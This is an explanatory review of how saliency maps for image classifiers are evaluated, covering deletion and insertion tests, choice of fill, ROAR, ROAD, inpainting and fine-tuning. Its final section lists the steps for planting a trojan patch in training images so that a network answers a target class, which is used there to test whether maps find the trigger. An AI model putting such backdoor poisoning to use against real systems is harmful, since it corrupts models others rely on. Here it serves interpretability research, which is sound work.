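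Picard and colleagues prove that, for any weighted sum, the gradient multiplied by the image, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce the best possible order when removed pixels are replaced with black, provided the methods also use black as their reference. The plain gradient ranks pixels by $w_i$ alone and can do worse. In the example, it happens to rank pixel 2 first, which is best when the replacement is black and worst when it is grey.

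They also claim that the gradient gives the best order if the evaluator adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. This has the wrong sign, because the noise averages 0.5 and adding it changes the score by $+w_i/2$ on average, which is a rise for any positive weight. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from altering the pixels with the smallest weights first, the reverse of the gradient's order. The claim would be true if the evaluator subtracted the noise. If the noise averaged zero, all orders would tie on average. The uniform-noise fill in their experiments replaces the pixel instead of adding to it, which for a weighted sum is equivalent on average to filling with grey. Their broader conclusion that the best order depends on the fill still holds, because the comparison of black and grey establishes it.

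### Rankings under eleven fills

The effect of a fill in a deep network is too complicated to calculate this way, so Picard and colleagues measured it. They ranked more than a dozen attribution methods on a ResNet-50 using 11 fills. Some were single colours, such as black or the average colour of the training images. Others were noise, shuffled pixels, or versions of the image with part of its frequency content scrambled.

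The deletion rankings changed a lot from one fill to another, so an author could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable fill. The insertion rankings were much more stable. For a vision transformer, deletion was just as unreliable, and insertion was somewhat less stable than for the ResNet-50. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which is equivalent to the gap that Su and Luo used, did not produce stable rankings either. Blücher and colleagues had earlier found this difference more consistent, but Picard and colleagues point out that Blücher's fills removed relatively little information.

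They argue that insertion's stability across fills is misleading and not a good reason to prefer it. At each step, they measured the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images they classed as out-of-distribution, while most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary images. They think insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly turn the filled image into something the network can handle. If so, every fill would favour the same methods, whether or not those methods are faithful.

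The comparison probably makes deletion look more reliable than it is. Much of a deletion score comes from the first few steps, when the image is almost intact and the class score is high. But the unaltered image contributes the same amount for every map. In the original cow example, Map A's ten class scores add up to 2.10, and 0.95 of that comes from the unaltered image. Maps differ in score only after the evaluator starts removing pixels, so the share of the score that comes from ordinary images is a poor measure of how reliable the ranking is.

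### Removing information without making the image unfamiliar

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in the pixels it replaces and to keep the altered image close to the training data. They measured removal by how low the logits fell, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image. Existing fills that removed more information and left less of the subject recognisable also moved the images further from the training data.

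They propose a fill made for the particular classifier. A search program looks for an image that brings all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\min_x \; \lVert h(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activations that the last layer receives. If they are all zero, the logits depend only on the last layer's constants, so nothing in the image favours any class. To keep the result from looking like pure noise, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for the training images and adjusts only the phases. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. When Picard and colleagues used them as fills, they removed information while moving the images less far than the usual fills did.

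Part of this success follows from the design. The distance from an image with zero activations to the nearest training image is the size of that training image's activations, so the distance is small if any training image has small activations. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The fill is neutral when it covers the whole image, but a partly filled photograph still has boundaries that could create artefacts. The two measures also don't show that the new fill ranks methods more faithfully, since that would require knowing which maps are right. And because each classifier gets its own fill, comparing scores between classifiers becomes even harder.

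### A map optimised for the insertion score

If maps score well on insertion for the wrong reasons, a search for the highest-scoring map should find one that is unfaithful. Zhang and McMillan (2025) ran such a search in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. Their program learns five nested masks for each photograph, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. It adjusts the masks to raise the logit of the predicted class and averages them into one map. They then scored the map with the standard insertion and deletion tests.

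These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. FG-VCE, a method that compares the predicted class with alternatives, had the best insertion score of the existing methods. The last column gives the share of the insertion score that was left after Zhang and McMillan disabled part of the network:

| Map | Insertion score | Deletion score | Share of insertion score kept |
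|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 46% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 34% |

The optimised map has by far the best insertion score of all the maps compared, but the worst deletion score. Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. This could be because it highlights scattered specks, which damage an intact photograph when removed but form nothing recognisable when inserted into an empty one. An evaluator who used only one test would choose a map that comes last on the other.

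To find out how the optimised map got its high score, Zhang and McMillan looked inside the network. The last block of feature detectors in a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, each of which records where in the image one learned feature occurs. For each unaltered photograph, they switched off the channel whose loss lowered the predicted class's probability most, then the next, and continued until the probability had fallen by half. They then ran the insertion test with those channels still off. If $A$ is the normal insertion score and $A_{-S}$ the score without the channels, the share kept is

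$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

A low $\rho$ means that the score depended on the channels behind the original prediction. In their main comparison, $\rho$ was between 0.38 and 0.46 for the existing methods and 0.82 for the optimised map. In a control on VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method. They conclude that the pixels chosen by the optimised map produce the right answer largely through other channels, which they call pathway rerouting.

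The high $\rho$ may also have another cause. The program pushes the logit as high as it can, and a very large logit can fall a long way before the probability changes much. The internal activations were much further in size from those of the original photograph than they were for the other maps. They were less unusual in direction, and closer to the original than those of Integrated Gradients. Excess strength may therefore account for part of the 82%. Under either explanation, the insertion score reflects something other than how the network classified the photograph.

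### The all-black-image check

Zhang and McMillan also ran their program on an image with no content, a check first used with an earlier attribution method called FGVis. They started with a completely black image and tried to make the network predict each class in turn, except the one it already predicted for black. The program could only choose a mask that set how the black image was blended with a second flat colour. That colour was zero after the usual preprocessing, which is not black, so the mask could produce shapes and shades by blending the two.

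The program succeeded for 97.1% of the 999 classes with the ResNet-50 and 99.5% with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. There was no photograph, so all the evidence for these classes must have come from the mask. This is an extreme form of mask leakage, in which the shape of the removed region carries information about the class.

They then changed the program to block any adjustment that would move the internal activations further from those of the original image. The success rate for the ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%. On ordinary photographs, the insertion score fell to 0.590, still slightly above FG-VCE's, and $\rho$ fell to 0.42. So most of the optimised map's advantage disappeared once the program could no longer use these artefacts.

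The check is most useful for methods that search for a mask, because they can exploit the network's responses directly. Grad-CAM doesn't adjust a mask to raise the score, so passing the check would mean little for it. The high success rates show that a method can get a high insertion score without being faithful, so the score alone is not enough evidence for a new method. They don't show that existing methods get their insertion scores this way.

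Zhang and McMillan note that $\rho$ can only compare methods. Every step of an insertion test changes the internal activations, so there is no threshold above which a map is definitely unfaithful. They add that the value of $\rho$ depends on which block they test and when they stop removing channels, and that switching a channel off may put the network in an unnatural state. For DeiT-Small they removed patches instead of channels, and this version did not separate the optimised map (0.453) from two existing methods (0.467 and 0.462). They demonstrated the problem only for insertion, with flat and blurred fills, on classifiers that give each image one label.

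### Diagnostics to run before trusting a removal score

Four checks can show whether unfamiliar images are distorting a test. The first three need only the classifier's outputs.

1. **Score the filled image.** Fill the whole image and record the most probable class, its probability and the score of the class under study. A constant fill needs only one run, but a blurred image needs its own run for each photograph. Then fill half of each image at random and count the predicted classes. If a few unrelated classes dominate, as mazes and crosswords did for Jain and colleagues, the fill is acting as evidence.
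2. **Change the fill.** Compare the rankings of the methods under different kinds of fill, such as a flat colour and blur. The raw scores will change anyway. If the best method changes, the test has not found a winner. If the rankings agree, the result is more credible but not certain, because different fills can share a bias.
3. **Remove in random order.** The random regions should have the same size and shape as those the map removes, since scattered pixels and compact blocks do different kinds of damage. One option is to use the same method's map of another photograph, which has a similar texture but little connection to this image. It also helps to remove the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the class score falls almost as fast as with the highest-ranked pixels first, the test is measuring mostly the damage.
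4. **Measure the distance from the training data.** Record the activations $h$ of the second-to-last layer for a large sample of training images $x_j$. For each altered image $x$, calculate the distance to the nearest one:

$$d(x) = \min_j \lVert h(x) - h(x_j) \rVert$$

Distances have no natural scale, so the evaluator should compare them with the distances of ordinary test images. One reasonable limit is the distance that only 5% of ordinary images exceed. Plotting $d$ below the deletion or insertion curve then shows the step at which the altered images exceed this limit.

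If a deletion test stays within the limit for the first 10% of pixels, the evaluator can report that part of the curve separately and give it more weight. An insertion test starts from the filled image, so it may not come within the limit until most of the photograph has been restored. As with the bird photographs of Gomez and colleagues, a large distance doesn't prove that the output is wrong. Nor does a small distance guarantee that it is right, since Picard and colleagues' fill stays close to the training data by this measure but doesn't look like a photograph of anything.

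## Retraining and realistic fills as repairs for removal tests

Diagnostics can show that a removal test is unreliable, but they don't fix it. Researchers have tried two repairs. Some train a network on the altered images, so that the test images match its training data. Others alter the images so slightly or so realistically that the original network can still handle them.

### Removing pixels and retraining

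Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". To test one attribution method:

1. Compute the original network's map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
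4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly as the pixels it ranks highest are removed. The retrained network was trained on images containing the fill throughout, so it has learned to ignore the fill.

A comparison on ImageNet strongly supports retraining. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the original photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than missing information.

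Retraining takes a great deal of computing. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered versions of three photograph collections and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. The table gives the percent accuracy on one collection, Food 101, after they removed 90% of the pixels. Networks trained on the unaltered photographs got 84.54%.

| Ranking | Highest-ranked removed (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked removed (higher is better) |
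|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Edge detector | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Gradient | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.87 | 82.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 75.69 | 77.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| VarGrad | 15.69 | 74.24 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34 | 73.05 |

The last two methods are variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

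ROAR uses only the left column. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad did worse than a random order, while the two variants did far better. Hooker and colleagues report that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level of removal, but in their own results Guided Backprop was slightly ahead of random on all three collections with 10% of the pixels removed.

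The two columns rank the methods very differently. SmoothGrad is the worst method in the left column and the best in the right, and every method that does worse than random in the left column does better than random in the right. An evaluator who ran only one version could recommend almost any of these methods, depending on which version they chose.

### A retrained network can use a different cue

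ROAR measures the accuracy of a network that the map was never meant to explain. Suppose a collection contains only cows in meadows and camels in deserts, in equal numbers. The original network looks only at the ground. A faithful map highlights the ground, and an unfaithful one highlights the animal. If the fill itself has no effect, the accuracies are:

| Removed pixels | Original network | Retrained network |
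|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Ground (faithful map) | 50% | 100% |
| Animal (unfaithful map) | 100% | 100% |

Without the ground, the original network does no better than chance. A new network trained on the images without the ground learns to tell a cow from a camel and loses no accuracy. ROAR gives the two maps the same score, although one of them is completely wrong about the original network.

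ROAR can also rank the unfaithful map above the faithful one, which is worse than a tie. Suppose 5% of the cows stand on sand and 5% of the camels on grass, so the original network, which relies on the ground, gets 95% right. A new network trained with the ground removed must use the animals, and its accuracy rises to 100%. One trained with the animals removed gets 95%. Lower accuracy means a better score, so the unfaithful map, which highlights the animals, wins. A removal test without retraining would have handled the spurious cue correctly.

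*GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR to test its own method, makes the same point more mildly, saying that ROAR scores indicate how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular network.

Hooker and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and they remove pixels at several levels so that a sudden late drop will reveal the redundancy. In the example, accuracy would drop suddenly once both the ground and the animal were missing. But this would happen with both maps, so the drop would show that there are two cues, but not which one the original network used.

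They also describe a decision stump, a simple model that ignores some of its inputs. For such a model, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one. They consider ROAR valid for deep networks because these let every input contribute. But a deep network may leave a useful input almost unused. The one that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied hardly reacted to a watermark that would have helped it recognise horses. ROAR is therefore safest when there is other evidence that the original network uses all the available cues, but such evidence is rare.

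### Pixels with negative scores

On Food 101, networks trained on only the tenth of pixels that the gradient ranked highest reached 78.82% accuracy, and those trained on only the lowest-ranked tenth reached 78.36%. If the gradient ranked pixels from most to least useful, the lowest tenth should have been nearly worthless.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) offers an explanation. The lowest-ranked pixels are those with large negative scores, not the irrelevant ones, which score near zero. Pixels with large negative scores often lie on the object too, and a new network can learn from them.

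A pixel can raise a class's logit and still get a negative score. Suppose a network distinguishes cows from buffalo, and without the horns in an image, the logits are 3 for "cow" and 1 for "buffalo". The probability of "cow" is 88%. The horns add 1 to the "cow" logit and 2 to the "buffalo" logit, so the probability of "cow" falls to 73%. A correct map of the probability gives the horns a negative score and ranks them last, so ROAR leaves them in the image, and the new network uses them to recognise cows.

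One remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. When Cai and colleagues did this for Integrated Gradients and removed 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell 6% below that for random removal. Hooker and colleagues had also found that squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking as ignoring the sign, made the basic methods slightly better than random. The poor ROAR results of these methods therefore come partly from the order of removal. But ignoring the sign discards information needed to test whether a map correctly separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

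Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, as in the right column of the table. Hooker and colleagues had rejected this version because the methods' results were too similar. Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels to test the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small collections. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random, and their order changed from one collection to the next. When Cai and colleagues kept the highest-ranked pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first on all three collections.

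They take this as a sign that the test works, because theory leads them to expect Integrated Gradients to do best. That is weak support, because a test biased towards Integrated Gradients would give the same result, and we wouldn't need the test if we already knew which method was best.

### The shape of the hole

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map marks exactly the cow's pixels and the evaluator paints them grey, a grey silhouette of the cow remains. The retrained network can learn to classify that silhouette as "cow". Its accuracy then stays high, and ROAR gives the map a poor score even though it marked the right pixels.

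Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this mask leakage using mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that $A$ provides about $B$. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if $A$ settles a choice between two equally likely options. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the evaluator removed, and $x'$ the altered image. The information that $x'$ and $M$ together provide about the class can be added up in either order:

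$$I(C;M) + I(C;x'|M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M|x')$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(C;x') = I(C;x'|M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M|x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, $I(C;x'|M)$ is the information about $C$ that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. $I(C;M)$ is the information about $C$ in the mask's shape. The last term is the information about $C$ that the mask would add once the altered image is known. If the fill makes the mask obvious, seeing the mask separately adds nothing, so the last term is zero and all of $I(C;M)$ counts toward the left side.

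Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a task of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose both answers are equally likely and removal guided by a perfect map deletes the whole object. The remaining pixels contain no information about the answer, so the first term on the right-hand side is 0, but the position of the hole reveals the answer, so $I(C;M)$ is 1 bit. With a black fill, the last term is 0 and a retrained network can answer correctly every time. If the fill hid the hole completely, the last term would be 1, the total would be 0, and the network could only guess.

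To measure how much real masks reveal about the class, they trained a network to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from the masks alone. The network saw which pixels a map had selected but not their colours. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images. A second network, trained to detect the pixels filled with the average colour, made almost no mistakes, so this usual fill did not hide the information in the masks.

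Leakage keeps accuracy high, which lowers a map's score when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and raises it when the lowest-ranked are removed first. When the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, smoothed Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. SmoothGrad's results on Food 101 show the same reversal, and leakage may be part of the reason.

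### Filling holes from the neighbouring pixels

To make the hole harder to see, Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The eight weights add up to 1. If some of the neighbours are missing too, their equations are linked, and a program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by the exact formula. This method is called noisy linear imputation.

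With this fill, the second network found it much harder to tell which pixels were original. The rankings of eight attribution methods also became more consistent. The table gives rank correlations:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
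| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last two rows led Rong and colleagues to drop retraining. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses the noisy linear fill and the original network. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Because ROAD runs the network that the map explains, it also avoids the problem of the cows and camels.

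Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage caused much of the earlier disagreement between the two orders. This explanation fits the retrained networks but fits the second row less well, because a network that was never retrained could not have learned what the holes mean. In that row, the fill probably helped by making the images less strange.

Agreement between two rankings does not prove that either is right, because both versions of the test could favour the same kind of map. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

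The fill works best for scattered pixels, which have original neighbours on most sides. If the test removes a whole cow from a large photograph, the equations can only spread the colours at the edge smoothly across the hole, leaving a noisy, cow-shaped smear. Cai and colleagues object that many methods define importance relative to a particular fill, so a test with another fill measures something else. The two-pixel example, in which the best map changed with the fill, supports this objection. But a map that does well only with its own fill is of limited use to people who want to know what the network relied on.

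### Smooth maps score better

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, the winners under ROAR, tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested whether this alone could explain a good score. They ran ROAR on bird photographs with two trivial controls. One removed random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies of the retrained networks:

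| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither the random pixels nor the rectangle is chosen using the network, but the rectangle looks like an excellent map. If the evaluator removes scattered pixels, a new network can infer most of the missing detail from the pixels in between, but it can't do this for a large block. Random pixels are therefore too easy for a method with compact maps to beat.

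Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps slightly, without using the network or the photograph. The blurred map got a better ROAR score than the original in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD had the same problem, as blurring improved its score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect for one method, InputIBA. InputIBA's ROAR score matched those of two competing methods with smoother maps once its own maps were smoothed.

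A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that blurring a map can't add information about the network, so Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score does not show that a map is more informative. In their artificial example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect score, even though it ignores the network.

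The conclusion is right, but the blurring results alone don't prove that the tests are biased. Although blurring adds no information, it may improve a noisy map by bringing out the region that matters, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings usually gives a value closer to the true temperature. The random rectangle is better evidence because it contained no information about the network. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's maps alongside its ROAR score. In their experiments, smoothness alone accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

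### Inpainting

An inpainting program fills a hole with realistic content that it generates from the rest of the picture. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used one called DeepFill to remove the birds from 1,000 photographs, and compared it with simpler fills. A network that had recognised 92.3% of the birds should do badly once they are gone:

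| Fill | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed more of the evidence than blur or grey and left a natural-looking scene. Noise removed even more, but the result looked nothing like a photograph.

Inpainting also made fills less likely to act as evidence for unrelated classes. LIME covers random regions with grey, and the classifier labelled about 20.5% of the resulting images as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When the regions were inpainted instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

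Agarwal and Nguyen used inpainting mainly to produce maps, not to test them. They added it to three attribution methods, including LIME, and scored the new maps with the ordinary deletion test, which sets pixels to zero. LIME's deletion score on ImageNet improved from 0.136 to 0.117, compared with 0.208 for random maps. The gain is notable because the test and the new method used different fills, but it doesn't show how well a deletion test with inpainting would work.

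Such a test would have trouble in its later steps. DeepFill can replace a bird with leaves, but when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and used DeepFill to replace the background, it filled the background with feathers and beaks. An insertion test, or a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, would often require this second kind of fill. Inpainting works better in the early steps of a deletion test, while most of the scene is still there.

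The fill program may also restore the removed evidence, a risk that led Xiao and colleagues to avoid realistic fills. If it replaces a cow's head with another head, the class score stays high, and the head wrongly appears not to matter. An evaluator can check a sample of filled images to see how often this happens.

DeepFill requires a moderate amount of computation. It takes about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, so a deletion test with 20 steps on 5,000 photographs would take about five and a half hours for each attribution method.

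### Changing every pixel by one grey level

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid holes altogether. They change each pixel value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction makes the network less confident:

$$X^* = X + \frac{1}{255}\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial X}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. The change is invisible to a person but usually alters the network's answer. If it doesn't, the evaluator skips the image. The test then restores the original values, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest, and records the probability of the correct class. With a good map, the probability recovers quickly.

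They compared this test with deletion and insertion for 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of networks and image collections. They also added two trivial controls, random noise, which should come last, and an edge detector, which should come second to last. In the new test, both did so all 15 times. In the deletion test, noise came last only twice. Insertion into a blurred image did much better, placing each control correctly 12 times. The new test's curves were also steadier, with the probability rising or staying level in 97% of the steps, compared with 67% for ordinary insertion.

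The trouble is that the test has a favourite. For such a small change, restoring pixel $i$ reduces the loss by about

$$\frac{1}{255}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_i}\right|$$

so the best possible order is close to the order of the gradient's absolute values. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did in fact come first and second, with average scores of 0.562 and 0.544. The best class-activation method got 0.496. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method currently available, but a test built on the gradient would probably favour gradient methods whether or not they were the most faithful.

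The test measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which differs from a pixel's contribution to the score. Even if the test measures sensitivity consistently, that is the wrong quantity for someone who wants to know which pixels produced the score.

It's also debatable whether the images are familiar to the network. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that the overall distribution of brightness hardly changes, and that training often includes small changes of colour. But the colour changes used in training are not chosen to mislead the network. An image that differs from a photograph by one grey level has pixel values close to the training data, but if it gets a completely different label, it affects the network very differently.

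### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Fine-tuning, a compromise between retraining and leaving the network alone, briefly trains the original network on altered images. Cai and colleagues tried two versions. One adjusts all the weights, using 20% of the training images. The other uses 10% of the images and adjusts only the last layer, leaving the layers that detect features unchanged. They estimate that the second version is about 100 times faster than full retraining when it also runs for a tenth as long. On their three small image collections, both versions ranked Integrated Gradients first, as full retraining did when it kept the highest-ranked pixels.

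Freezing most of the network reduces the problem of the cows and camels, because a new last layer can't use animals if the original network never learned to detect them. But the original network may detect animals without giving them any weight in its decision, and the new last layer could then start to use them.

Mask leakage also remains possible. The networks train on images whose holes are determined by the map, so the last layer can learn to predict the class from the holes themselves. Because this test keeps the highest-ranked pixels and gives maps better scores for higher accuracy, leakage now raises a map's score instead of lowering it.

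An evaluator could avoid this by fine-tuning on randomly chosen holes, which carry no information about the class. One fine-tuned network would then be enough for every attribution method. But holes cut by a real map may look quite unlike random ones, so they would still be somewhat unfamiliar to the network.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) also relies on fine-tuning. It reports that, on several types of data, fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect of unfamiliar inputs and made the test better at judging explanations than earlier tests. It leaves for future work both blurred fills and fine-tuning with little training data, so hospitals and other users with few images can't yet assume the approach will suit them.

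### Combining both removal orders

A simpler repair uses the gap between the scores for the two removal orders. Damage that depends only on how many pixels are missing affects both curves, so much of it cancels out.

The cow example shows how this works. When each black patch also halved the contribution of the remaining ones, the deletion test put Map B, which wrongly outlines the animal, slightly ahead of a random order. With the other order added, the scores are:

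| Map | Highest first | Lowest first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (faithful) | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Map B (plausible) | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

A higher difference is better. Map B is now correctly below random, but the differences are tiny compared with those for ideal removal, which would be 0.58 for Map A and −0.16 for Map B. Subtraction removes some of the bias, but it can't recover the evidence that the damage has hidden. In a real experiment, random variation between images could easily exceed 0.06.

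The method takes only twice as much computation as a single test. Blücher and colleagues found the combined measure more consistent, but it did not stabilise the rankings when Picard and colleagues varied the fill.

Cai and colleagues combine the two orders with fine-tuning of the last layer. They measure the area between the two accuracy curves, ignoring the sign of the scores when they remove the most relevant pixels first. On ImageNet, the results were:

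| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients did well on one network and hardly better than random on the other. Cai and colleagues attribute the poor result to the method and show how it can fail, using the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The two inputs are equal along this path, so the function stays at zero and Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Smoothing helps because the noise moves the calculation off the straight path.

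This account is plausible, but Cai and colleagues interpreted the results inconsistently. They counted Integrated Gradients' good results on the small collections in favour of the test, but its bad results on Swin-T against the method. Telling a bad map from a bad test requires a case in which the right map is known.

### Repairs in recent papers

Many papers from 2026 don't use any of these repairs. *FRInGe*, *Saliency-R1* and Su and Luo, for example, all rely on ordinary fills. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) used ROAD to test their attribution method, which looks for groups of pixels that affect the output jointly. They rejected insertion and deletion because they create artefacts and unfamiliar images, and ROAR because retraining takes too much computation.

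Their method had the best ROAD score on all eight combinations of four networks and two image collections. For the VGG network on ImageNet, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.13 for Integrated Gradients. But in their main experiments they assume, without checking, that ROAD avoids unfamiliar images. The strongest evidence for this assumption is the rank correlations of Rong and colleagues, which come from the tiny images of CIFAR-10. They also report supporting results for the larger photographs of Food 101, but neither set of results shows how VGG reacts to the fill on ImageNet.

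Song and colleagues also found that ROAD tends to give higher scores to smoother maps, which may favor the method of Mehrotra and colleagues. By default, that method uses a segmentation program to keep each group of pixels within one region of the image, so its maps are compact. When Mehrotra and colleagues left out the program, VGG's score fell from 0.65 to 0.59 on bird photographs but hardly changed on ImageNet (0.34 to 0.33). The drop for birds could mean that the program helped to find the right pixels, or that ROAD gave higher scores to the neater shapes.

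Two of the diagnostics for ordinary removal tests would also help here. One measures how far the filled images are from the training data. The other is a control that removes random regions with the same shapes as those the method selects. If removing the random regions lowers accuracy almost as much as removing the selected ones, the score mostly reflects the regions' shape.

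## Tests in which the important pixels are known in advance

When a saliency map does badly on a box test or a removal test, either the map or the test may be at fault. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by adding a feature to the images, training a network to rely on it, and checking whether the map highlights it. The added feature's pixels are the ground truth because they are the ones that should matter to the network.

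Tests with a planted region avoid the main weakness of each of the other tests. The experimenter has chosen what the classifier uses, and no pixels have to be removed because the evaluator only compares the map with the planted region. The scoring works as in a box test, with the planted region as the box.

### Training a network to respond to a patch

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, borrowed a technique from computer security. Attackers can tamper with training images so that a network gives a particular answer whenever it sees a certain trigger, a flaw known as a trojan or backdoor. For a test of saliency maps, the steps are:

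1. Choose a small picture as the patch, such as a smiley, and a target class, such as bullfrog.
2. Paste the patch at random places in a few training images and change their labels to the target class.
3. Train an existing network on these images along with the ordinary ones.
4. Paste the patch into new images and check that the network now answers "bullfrog".
5. Compute maps for the target class and compare them with the area of the patch.

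Casper and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of a 224 by 224 image, and appeared in one of every 3,000 training images. They varied the patch's colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network would not learn to associate sharp edges with the target class. With each of the four patches inserted, the network classified 92% to 98% of new images as the target class.

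They then tested 16 attribution methods on 100 patched images, with an edge detector as a trivial control. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, both on this network and on a VGG19. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. These are poor results for an easy task, since the test images already contained the trigger and an engineer looking for an unknown flaw would not usually have such images.

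Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used emoji patches to evaluate SPADE, which removes the network connections that matter least for one image before an attribution method makes its map. They kept only images that the network classified correctly without the patch and assigned to the target class with it. Their score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the patch has a higher map score than a randomly chosen pixel outside it. A random map gets 50%. On 111 images, ten methods scored between 85% and 98% without SPADE, averaging 91.01%. SPADE raised the average to 96.55%.

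A map can have an AUROC of 90% even if the pixels it ranks highest all lie outside the patch. Suppose the patch covers 8% of the image, and a map ranks a tenth of the outside pixels above the whole patch, and the patch above everything else. Its AUROC is 90%, but none of the top 9% or so of its pixels are in the patch. The study also has no edge detector or other trivial control for the patch test, so we can't tell how much of the 91% comes from an emoji being easy to see.

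### Why the two studies disagree about occlusion

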